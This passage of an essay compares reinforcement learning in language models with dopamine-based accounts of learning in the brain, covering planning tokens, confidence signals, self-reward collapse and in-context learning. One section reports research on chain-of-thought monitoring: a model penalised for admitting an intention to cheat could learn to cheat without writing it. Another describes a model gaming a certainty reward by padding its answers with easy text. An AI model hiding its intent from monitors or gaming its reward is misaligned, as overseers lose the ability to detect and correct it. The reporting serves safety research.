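Training might still create levels of control inside a single policy, as *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asserts in its title. The paper distinguishes planning tokens, which outline the strategy for a solution, from tokens that carry out the steps. It also compares planning tokens with the uncertain, or high-entropy, tokens that some training methods favour. Most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. At many of the others, the model was uncertain only about phrasing. If the same 30 per cent threshold applies to both findings, planning tokens make up less than 6 per cent of the text. A method that updates only high-entropy tokens therefore includes most planning tokens, but most of the tokens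 it updates are not used for planning.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to select tokens at "critical branching points". Updating only the top 10 per cent of tokens substantially improved models of several sizes. This makes it more plausible that a small part of a response matters most to learning, but a critical branching point could be either a plan or a single step of algebra.

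*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) makes the division explicit in a robot-control model that writes plan tokens, which describe a rough course of action, before it writes execution tokens. When the two kinds of token had separate vocabularies, adding a plan raised the success rate from 95.4 to 96.6 per cent, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. The paper argues that separate vocabularies weaken the plan's influence because the model has to translate from one to the other. If so, a plan may work better when it is written in the same kind of token as the actions, as it already is in a chain of thought. But the gain did not come from RLVR, so it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers would produce such plans.

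Slower control can also take place in the residual stream. Venhoff and colleagues' combined system used internal directions for kinds of reasoning step, such as setting a subgoal, while the base model chose the words. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi and colleagues went further by training a second network to control the residual stream of a model that predicts actions in simulated movement tasks. Each control signal produced a meaningful sequence of actions, and the network also learned when to end it. Reinforcement learning over these signals solved new tasks with rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning over single actions failed. The base models were trained on movement rather than language, so it remains to be shown that a chain of thought divides into such sequences equally well.

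### Architecture, representation and learning signal

Whether language models lack hierarchy depends on which part of the system one compares.

| Part of the system | Frank and Badre's network | Language model under standard RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An anterior loop influences the output gates of a posterior one | The same network computes every token |
| Learned representation | The unit for red comes to mean "use the shape" | Planning phrases and internal directions for kinds of step |
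| Learning signal | Dopamine trains every level, with more credit to the gates that took part | Every token in a response gets the same advantage |

Language models have no separate levels in their architecture or standard learning signal, but their learned representations can have them. A transformer's layers all run for each token, so the upper layers don't work on a slower time scale than the lower ones.

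The learning signal in Frank and Badre's network is not very hierarchical either, because success at every level depends on the same final reward. Other theories of the brain separate the levels more clearly. *Neuronal encoding in prefrontal cortex during hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Chiang and Wallis, 2018) describes options, which are groups of simple actions that a learner treats as one longer action. Reaching a subgoal reinforces an option and can produce a prediction error separate from the one for the final reward. In the pencil problem, correct multiplication could count as success for that step even if the division then went wrong, whereas standard RLVR gives the step no separate credit.

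### Transfer to a new task

A gate can learn separately from the content it lets through, so a gating policy should be useful in a new task that uses the same gates at the same moments. Bhandari and Badre (2017) tested this in people in *Learning and transfer of working memory gating policies*. Each trial presented a number, a letter and a symbol, and the number determined whether the letter or the symbol was relevant. When the number came first, participants could store only the relevant item. When it came last, they had to store both items and select the relevant one when they responded.

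In two experiments, participants learned a gating policy in one context and applied it in another. The transfer depended on the order of events in the task rather than on shared links between stimuli and responses. Sabah, Meiran and Dreisbach (2021), in *Examining the Trainability and Transferability of Working-Memory Gating Policies*, note that policies carried over even to a task with a different order. This could be a disadvantage, since someone used to storing both items might keep doing so when one is enough.

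A learned rule can also hinder later learning. In the 2010 picture task, ten people did the version with a rule before the version without one. The more they seemed to rely on the rule, the worse they tended to do on the second version (correlation −0.74). The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if they had learned an abstract way of controlling attention and then applied it where it didn't work.

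Sabah and colleagues tested whether the benefits extend to less similar tasks. They gave 80 students six blocks of practice with the number either first or last. Students who practiced with the number first did better at switching between two ways of classifying pictures, but the type of practice made no difference in a task with an A followed by an X. The two groups already differed in speed before practice, so the positive result is tentative.

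The closest evidence from transformers comes from the April 2026 version of *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, which adds tests of transfer to the earlier work. Gate-like attention developed when any symbol could belong to either register, but not when each register had its own set of symbols and the model didn't need gates. Models that developed it generalised better to new inputs and task demands. The task was harder with more items, even though all of them stayed in the context. Gating policies from earlier training partly made up for this. A transformer can therefore reuse a control policy, as the gating account predicts. But these models, like the earlier ones, learned without reward, so the result doesn't show that reward on one task would teach a policy that speeds up another.

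Better scores on new mathematics problems after RLVR don't show it either, because the new problems share facts and methods with the training problems as well as structure. The fairest test would change the content completely but keep the order in which the model has to store, select and combine information. The prediction would be supported if the model learned the new task faster after practicing the same order than after equally successful practice with another order, especially if practicing the other order slowed learning.

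Even with the same structure, transfer may depend on how a learner spreads credit over time. *Learning to use working memory*, which models rats learning rules in a maze, explains why the animals needed fewer trials to learn a rule after it was reversed. The reversal changed the correct turn but not what the rats had to remember. In the version of the model that reproduced this advantage, credit faded so quickly that the second-to-last action got only about 3 per cent as much as the final one. The choice of turn therefore changed quickly, while the memory policy hardly changed.

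Equal credit for every step doesn't provide this protection. Suppose the learner in the letter task stores the letter 90 per cent of the time when the correct names for A and B are swapped. At first, storing the letter always leads to a wrong answer, while ignoring it and guessing is still right half the time. With η = 1 and full credit, the average update lowers θ by 0.045 per trial, so the learner starts to unlearn a useful memory policy. With 3 per cent of the credit, the average update is only about −0.001, which gives the learner time to correct the names first. Under RLVR, a model could abandon a good plan in the same way when only the last step needs to change. Gates alone don't prevent this, since the standard actor-critic version of the rat model also had them and failed to reproduce the rats' advantage.

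## Reward generated inside the brain and reward from an external verifier

The rats in the maze either found food or didn't, so they eventually got feedback on every choice. Most human thinking never gets such feedback. Nobody grades a person's guess about why a friend is annoyed, and the consequences of a career plan may appear years later, when they are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that has happened.

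People can still improve a thought without new information. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), describes people who believe they understand how a zip works until they try to explain it. In another experiment, participants unknowingly judged arguments they had written themselves, and they rejected their own invalid ones about two-thirds of the time. Lombrozo also gives an example from GPT-4, which denied that 420 is 60 per cent of 700, then calculated 0.6 × 700 and corrected itself. But this did not change GPT-4's parameters. For a way of thinking to become a habit through the mechanism in gating models, dopamine has to respond to some signal, and if nobody marks the answer, that signal has to come from inside the brain.

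### Candidates for an internal reward

Information may be one source of reward generated inside the brain. In 2009 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let monkeys choose whether to find out in advance how much water they were about to get. Knowing didn't change the amount, but the monkeys preferred to know, and the dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. A thought that seems likely to settle a question might therefore produce some reward before anyone confirms the answer.

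Progress may be another reward that the brain generates itself. Dopamine often ramps up as an animal gets closer to a goal, and people seem to notice when they are getting better at something. Ten and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among several learning games, one of which was impossible to learn. People's choices depended partly on how fast they were improving. The study didn't measure dopamine, so the link between learning progress and dopamine is still a guess.

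Solving a problem by sudden insight is also pleasant. Tik and colleagues (2018) found activity in the ventral striatum when people solved word puzzles this way. But the pleasure is not a reliable sign of truth. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people factual claims with one word scrambled. People who unscrambled the word rated the claim as truer, even when it was false, especially if the solution came with an "aha" feeling.

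Mental effort has the opposite effect, because people usually avoid it unless they get something in return. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) offered 50 people money to do harder versions of a memory task. Those who produced more dopamine in the caudate, a part of the dorsal striatum, were more willing to accept, apparently because they gave more weight to the money than to the effort. Dopamine plays a similar role in OpAL, where it shifts the balance between benefits and costs at the moment of choice. A language model rewarded only for its answer is not penalized for the effort of producing it.

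### Confidence as a teaching signal

Researchers have tested confidence as a replacement for feedback more directly than the other candidates. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, had 29 women judge the tilt of a faint striped patch shown in visual noise for a tenth of a second. Participants rated their confidence before answering and never learned whether they were right.

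They improved anyway. After training they could judge fainter patches than before, but only around the reference axis they had practised with, and part of this advantage was still there ten weeks later. Guggenmos and colleagues explain the improvement with a model in which confidence takes the place of reward:

δ = c − c̄

c̄ ← c̄ + α_c δ

Δw_ij = α_w δ E_i A_j

Here c is the confidence on the current trial and c̄ is the expected confidence, a running average. E_i is the activity of a detector for one tilt, A_j is the activity of a unit that favours one answer, and w_ij is the connection between them. The two α's are learning rates.

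Suppose a participant expects a confidence of 0.60 but feels 0.80. The error of +0.20 strengthens the connections that were active. With the study's median learning rate of 0.533, expected confidence rises to about 0.71. If the next patch produces a confidence of 0.60, the error is −0.11 and the connections active on that trial weaken, which can help if they were passing on noise.

In the brain scans, activity followed this error in the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. The link with learning was weaker. People with a stronger signal in the left ventral striatum improved more (correlation 0.40), but the correlation on the right was 0.27 and could have been chance. Nobody manipulated the signal, so the study doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

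Participants could learn from their own confidence here because it tracked their accuracy. They were close to guessing when their confidence was low and became more accurate as it rose. If confidence replaces feedback, people whose confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones should learn more without feedback. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (2018) tests this prediction and, according to its title, confirms it.

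Confidence can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) had 64 people learn by trial and error which symbols paid the most money. In the middle of each block, the experimenters hid the payouts for 5 to 15 trials, although participants knew they would still receive the money. Over those trials, participants' confidence rose but their accuracy stayed the same. Their choices between the same two symbols also tended to become more consistent, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

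The model that fitted these choices best changes the value v of the chosen symbol by

Δv = γ(c − c̄)

where γ sets how strongly confidence affects value. A person who already prefers a symbol chooses it with high confidence, which raises its value, which makes the next choice more confident still. This loop doesn't depend on whether the symbol is actually the better one.

A separate baseline of expected confidence for each symbol could stop the loop, because the error would shrink as people got used to feeling sure about that symbol. But the best-fitting model uses a single average for all symbols, so a favourite symbol can keep producing positive errors. Ptasczynski and colleagues are cautious about this detail because several versions of the model made similar predictions. The best-fitting model also predicted a small gain in accuracy that did not occur, and participants' ratings of the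 symbols' values showed no reliable spread.

### A verdict on a thought while it lasts

Confidence in these experiments follows a decision. A more ambitious hypothesis is that the brain evaluates a thought as soon as it forms, before the person does anything about it. It runs as follows:

1. The cortex settles on one thought, such as going to the gym.
2. Learned predictors, partly in the striatum, forecast what the thought would lead to, such as sore legs or company.
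3. Largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these forecasts with current signals, such as hunger and pain, into an overall verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and can guide behaviour. If it is bad, the thought fades and the cortex produces another, such as going to a café.

The verdict also trains the cortex, which gradually produces thoughts that receive better verdicts. In PBWM, a learned cue can trigger dopamine before the final reward arrives. Under this hypothesis, a thought can also trigger dopamine, without any outside event.

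The evidence that brainstem circuits evaluate each option an animal considers is indirect. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when rats pause at a fork in a maze, cells in the hippocampus represent first one path ahead and then the other. This fits the idea that animals consider options in sequence, but it doesn't show that brainstem circuits evaluate each one. Much of the remaining support comes from introspection.

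If the hypothesis is right, reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, not just on what happens. Someone could then learn to daydream about finishing a book instead of writing it. The innate circuits offer some protection because they can override a learned forecast with signals that thinking can't easily change, such as hunger.

### A program with an answer key

In RLVR, the reward comes from outside the model. For the pencil problem, the program only checks whether the final number is 6, so a response with two errors that cancel out gets a 1, and a response with a single slip at the end gets a 0.

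The program doesn't score the chain of thought, so training changes the chain only through the advantage it shares with the answer. Developers could also score the reasoning, for example with a process reward model, but some choose not to. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

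The reason concerns supervision rather than accuracy. Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. If a grader penalised such admissions, the model could learn to cheat without writing them.

Developers sometimes expose chains of thought to the grader by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against it. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review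 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic also reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos, as Redwood Research notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Under the hypothesis of innate circuits, the brain evaluates a person's thoughts themselves. Developers who follow OpenAI's recommendation deliberately avoid basing reward on a model's thoughts, so that people can monitor the model by reading them. This reason has no counterpart in the brain models, where nobody needs to read the thoughts.

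### Models that mark their own answers

A verifier needs an answer key, and many questions don't have one. Pan and colleagues therefore list self-reward as a third kind of reward design, alongside fixed rules and learned reward models. Of the two best-known versions, one rewards a model for agreement among its answers, and the other rewards it for certainty about its own text.

In the first version, the model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method as *TTRL* in 2025. It roughly tripled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, although the model was trained on the test problems, without their answers.

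Voting can supply information that no single answer contains. If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of nine answers is right 73 per cent of the time. If the model is instead right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time, and training will usually push the model further from the truth. Wrong answers do less harm when they are scattered. A model that solves the pencil problem in 25 per cent of attempts will still tend to reward itself for the correct answer, 6, if no other answer is as common, but will tend to reward itself for 7 if 40 per cent of its attempts end in 7.

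When the reward comes from a majority vote, GRPO computes the same advantages whether the majority is right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 6, but five of eight responses give 7 and three give 6. The wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29, the same values they would get from a verifier whose answer key listed 7.

The second version needs no voting. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues described in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards a response of T tokens for its self-certainty:

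SC = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ π_t)

π_t is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.12, and probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 give 1.19. Nothing in the formula depends on which token is correct.

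Even so, Intuitor did about as well as GRPO with an answer key on mathematics benchmarks, and better on programming problems, which neither method used in training. Rewarding low entropy can also improve reasoning, as the earlier result showed. These measures also score the whole response, including the chain of thought, but for its certainty rather than its content. It is still unclear whether this makes the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

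### From gains to collapse

The gains often don't last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that rewarding the model's majority answer at first worked about as well as rewarding the correct one. With more training, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

A model can exploit a reward for certainty in similar ways. In one of the Intuitor experiments, a fixed copy of the starting model measured the certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to end its answers with a second problem that it had already solved, because the easy text raised its average certainty score. This did not happen when the current model measured its own certainty. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) compared several internal rewards and found that they first improved base models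 and then made them worse, sometimes worse than before training. Models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained little.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across methods. It argues that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if the model's most probable answers are mostly correct and hurts performance if they aren't. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of training.

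GRPO's baseline probably makes the problem worse. Guggenmos and colleagues' learner compares its confidence with a running average, so it learns less and less from the same high confidence. GRPO keeps no such average and divides by the spread within each group, so eight responses with certainties between 0.90 and 0.91 can produce advantages as large as eight between 0.1 and 0.9. Training therefore keeps favouring greater certainty for as long as the responses differ in certainty at all.

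### When random rewards work

Some of the early gains may not come from the internal reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including a few that should have taught it nothing useful. The table shows how much each raised its MATH-500 score.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
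| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Majority voting raised this model's score by 27 points, but we can learn little about voting from that increase, because at most about 6 of those points exceed the gain from random rewards.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the gains they observed to clipping, which favours tokens that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and it is more accurate when it does. Training made this habit more common whether or not the reward was related to the answers. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a habit, mostly did not benefit from random or wrong rewards.

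Later work offers contamination as an explanation. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word, evidently because it had seen the test during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards brought consistent improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the study of random rewards and entropy, disputes that contamination is the whole explanation. It found that a loss of entropy was not enough to improve a model, and proposes a way that random rewards could help even on problems the model has not seen.

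These explanations can all be partly right, and none of them implies that reward is generally irrelevant. Accurate rewards mattered on the new problems and on the other model families. But a test score can rise substantially when training only makes an existing behavior more frequent, so an experiment on internal rewards needs a random reward as a control and should include models outside the Qwen family. Many of the 2025 results come from experiments that lack one or both.

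### Learning without a teacher, or learning to feel sure

The analogy breaks down here in two ways. A brain with an internal reward can learn where no verifier exists, as the participants did with the striped patches, whereas a model under standard RLVR learns nothing from a problem without an answer key. But the verifier also gives a wrong answer a 0 however confident the model was. The participants who became more confident about their symbols without choosing better had no such check while the payouts were hidden.

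Models trained on their own confidence show both effects, usually one after the other. At first they improve without external feedback, because their common answers are right more often than their rare ones. Once training has used up that information, it keeps rewarding certainty, and the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. This later collapse is better documented than the early improvement. It appears across several methods, while some of the early gains shrink when we subtract the gains that random rewards can produce.

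People rarely collapse so completely, possibly because they keep getting feedback that doesn't depend on how certain they are. In Ptasczynski and colleagues' experiment, the payouts returned after at most 15 trials, and being certain of having eaten doesn't relieve hunger. A model trained only on its own certainty gets no such feedback. The same parameters also produce both the answer and the measure of certainty, so each update that makes a response more likely tends to raise its reward.

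One prediction from research on confidence carries over to language models. People whose confidence tracks their accuracy should learn more without feedback, and He, Zuo and colleagues found that internal rewards work when a model's initial confidence matches its correctness and fail when it doesn't. Any learner that grades its own work depends on how accurately it grades, so this parallel isn't specific to dopamine or the striatum. A developer could estimate in advance whether self-training is likely to help by checking, on a few hundred problems with known answers, whether the model is more confident when it is right.

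## Lifelong learning and weights frozen after training

A language model normally learns from reward only until its release, after which its weights stay fixed. In the brain models, every outcome that differs from expectation changes synapses in the striatum, throughout life. A salesperson who loses a sale by forgetting a customer's budget may be a little more likely to keep the next customer's budget in mind, whereas a released model that makes the same mistake begins its next conversation with the same weights.

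Both systems change on at least three time scales.

| Time scale | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task | Prefrontal activity changes, and so do striatal synapses | The context grows, along with the keys and values computed from it |
| Across tasks | Dopamine changes synapses over months and years | RLVR changes the weights during a limited training phase |
| Before learning from reward | Early development builds the circuits | Pretraining sets the weights |

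Development and pretraining are only roughly alike, because a child learns from reward while the brain is still developing. More importantly, a brain keeps changing its synapses while it works on a task, whereas a released model's weights are frozen. If learning always required changes to synapses or weights, a released model could not learn from reward.

### A bandit player with fixed weights

A network with fixed weights can still learn, because its activity can store what happened and change what it does next. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, argue that the brain learns this way too. In their theory, called meta-reinforcement learning, dopamine slowly trains a network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. After many related tasks, the network's activity carries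 out a second, faster learning procedure by itself. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop.

The simplest example in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose two arms pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The researchers trained a network on 20,000 such machines, with 100 trials on each. On every trial, the network received its last action, the last reward and the trial number. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new machines. The network still tried both arms and came to choose the better one more often.

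A made-up network with a single unit can show how this works. Its activity h represents the evidence in favour of the right arm:

h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + u_t

p(right) = 1/(1 + e^−h_t)

The input u is +1 if the right arm gives a reward or the left one doesn't, and −1 if the left arm gives a reward or the right one doesn't. The weights in these equations never change.

| Choice and outcome | h afterwards | Probability of choosing right next |
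|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 50% |
| Left, no reward | 1.00 | 73% |
| Right, reward | 1.90 | 87% |
| Right, reward | 2.71 | 94% |
| Right, no reward | 1.44 | 81% |

With a new machine, h returns to zero. The network forgets which arm was better but still knows how to find out.

This rule suits machines whose two probabilities add up to one, so that a failure on the left arm is as informative as a success on the right. Networks trained on such machines found the better arm faster than networks trained on machines with unrelated probabilities. When the probabilities were unrelated, the network did better than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the optimal strategy. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run may do worse. Without reward as an input, the network performed at chance.

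The fast learning procedure can differ greatly from the slow one that produced it. In a bandit task whose reward probabilities sometimes changed, the network's choices implied a learning rate thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. The implied rate also rose when the probabilities changed more often, as it does in people.

The theory is compatible with gating. The networks contained input, output and maintenance gates, and Wang and colleagues note that such networks inspired the striatal gating theory. But they think the effect needs only recurrent connections, so the theory's success is not evidence for gates.

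*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice. The animals chose between two spouts, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. After every choice, the researchers used light to block the strengthening of synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Over 30 sessions, five treated mice were slower than five control mice to learn to use recent rewards. In mice that were already expert, the same treatment did not impair learning from trial to trial, but silencing the region did. This fits the theory well, but synapses elsewhere, including in the striatum, could still change, so the experiment doesn't show that expert mice learn through activity alone.

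### Do language models use rewards in their context?

A frozen language model could learn in the same way if its context contained earlier attempts and their rewards. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They added each attempt to the next prompt, along with numerical scores that GPT-4.1 itself had given it. The model solved 90 per cent of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49 per cent when it made independent attempts.

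Results were worse when the researchers set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts. The zeros don't isolate the effect of reward, however, because they mark every attempt as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, the only model tested with its reasoning mode on, the method led in creative writing but not in mathematics. It solved 80 per cent of AIME problems, while a method in which the model criticises its own answers, without numerical rewards, solved 83 per cent.

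*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, October 2026) used cleaner controls, keeping the attempts in the context but reversing, randomising or removing their rewards. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science laboratory, the model still improved about as much as with the true rewards. Even with reversed rewards, it did clearly better than without any earlier attempts.

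They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts under each condition. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem (3.9 per cent) improved more with true rewards than with either random or reversed ones. Another 133 improved regardless of the rewards, and 213 did not improve. The test may understate the effect of reward, because ties counted as evidence against an effect, and a problem that a model solved under every condition could only produce a tie.

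Rewards had a small effect on which programs the model repeated. Seeing ten earlier programs, without rewards, raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16 to 34 per cent. Adding true rewards made the model repeat the best program more often (3.0 per cent, up from 1.8) and the worst less often (2.5 per cent, down from 3.1). Kwon and colleagues estimate that reward had about 14 per cent as much effect as seeing the program. Their models were small or mid-sized, so larger ones may use rewards better.

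This is almost the opposite of the bandit network, which could do nothing without its reward input. The meta-learning theory suggests that the difference comes from training. The bandit network was trained to maximize its total reward over 100 trials, so it benefited from using earlier rewards. Standard RLVR scores each rollout separately and never shows the model the score, so the model gets no such benefit.

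Training across attempts should then help, and there is some evidence that it does. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, which trains agents for long-term reward over several attempts and has them write reflections on the feedback. These agents, with their weights fixed at test time, outperformed agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 per cent on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 per cent on Minesweeper and 19 per cent in a simulated web shop. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that language models explored too little in bandit tasks and that reinforcement learning on their own chains of thought made them explore more.

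A chain of thought may do part of the fast learning. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models looked for the one button in four that usually showed red. They could press buttons 2 to 15 times before answering. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models used the evidence as well as people, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. The presses earned no reward, so the experiment concerns learning from evidence rather than from reward.

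### Training that continues after release

A model loses what it learned in its context when that context is gone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes this point about corrections from users, which improve a model's next answer but have no effect once they leave the context. The bandit network has the same limitation, whereas a brain can also store what it learns in its synapses.

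Researchers are trying to add this missing step. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) builds on the observation that a model often gives a better answer after a user's follow-up message. The method trains the model to behave more as it would if it had already seen that message, which moves a lesson from the context into the weights. It needs no numerical reward, which is useful because real use mostly produces feedback in words, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out.

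*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updated an agent's weights while it was in use. On one adversarial task, this helped more with later situations than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less. The system stored old rollouts and trained on them repeatedly, which was important for learning from few examples. The hippocampus also replays past experiences during rest and sleep, and many neuroscientists think this helps the cortex learn from them.

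Continued training can damage old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised training on example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a larger robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised training had lowered them substantially.

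The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting policy π₀ on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Suppose a model uses one correct method 60 per cent of the time, uses another 20 per cent of the time, and is wrong the remaining 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning might change these shares to 74, 25 and 1 per cent, a divergence of 0.43 from the original model. Supervised training on examples of the second method might change them to 4, 95 and 1 per cent, a divergence of 1.91. Both trained models are right 99 per cent of the time, but the second has changed far more.

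This divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct answers closest to the starting policy. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old skills by training on answers that the model already tends to give, not through reward itself.

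These tests measured skills unrelated to the new task, so they don't contradict the falling pass@256 scores under RLVR, where models lost alternative solutions to the kind of problem they were being trained on.

### Practice without shortcuts

With practice, people often stop working through the steps of a familiar problem, which psychologists call automatisation. A child who once counted on her fingers to add 4 and 3 later just knows the answer. But practice can also make reasoning less demanding without replacing it with a habit. Economides and colleagues reported in 2015 that a second task normally interferes with people's ability to plan ahead, but not if they have practised the planning task beforehand.

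A frozen model can't do either across conversations. If a thousand people ask it the same question separately, it will reason about as long for the last person as for the first. Software could store the answer in a file for the model to read, but the model would be no quicker without the file.

Automatisation could still happen during training, when the weights change. If it did, one might expect chains of thought to shorten as a model masters a task, but the evidence on length is mixed:

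- In mathematics, chains often grow. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on chains of thought tended to write longer chains and to be more accurate, although accuracy fell once a chain passed its best length.
- On a task about the relevance of search results, *LORE* (2025) found that responses became shorter and then levelled off while performance improved.
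- In long-form writing, *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) found that the amount of thinking levelled off.

*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best chain length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for stronger models within the same family. This helps explain the differences, since training could lengthen chains at first, as the model learns to solve problems that need more steps, and shorten them later.

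The length of the shortest correct answer so far is a misleading sign of automatisation, because it can only fall as more samples come in, even if the model never changes. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that the average of this length fell from about 5,500 to 1,000 tokens over some 55 training steps, while the average response fell from about 8,000 to 6,300.

Length is also a poor measure of automatisation under RLVR, because the usual reward does not penalise extra thinking. Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy stops thinking depends on discounting, which reduces the value of delayed rewards. A model trained without discounting or a length penalty can keep writing steps it no longer needs. Adding a length penalty may shorten chains whether or not the model has mastered the task.

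A better measure is the model's accuracy when it has to answer immediately. If practice makes a method automatic, this accuracy should rise more on practised problems than on new problems of the same difficulty. Changing the numbers in the practised problems would show whether the model had learned a faster method or memorised the answers.

The closest existing evidence for automatisation is that chains of thought become less causally important on some short tasks. But models trained without any chain did about as well on those tasks, so the written steps may never have been necessary, whereas a child who stops counting on her fingers did need them at first.
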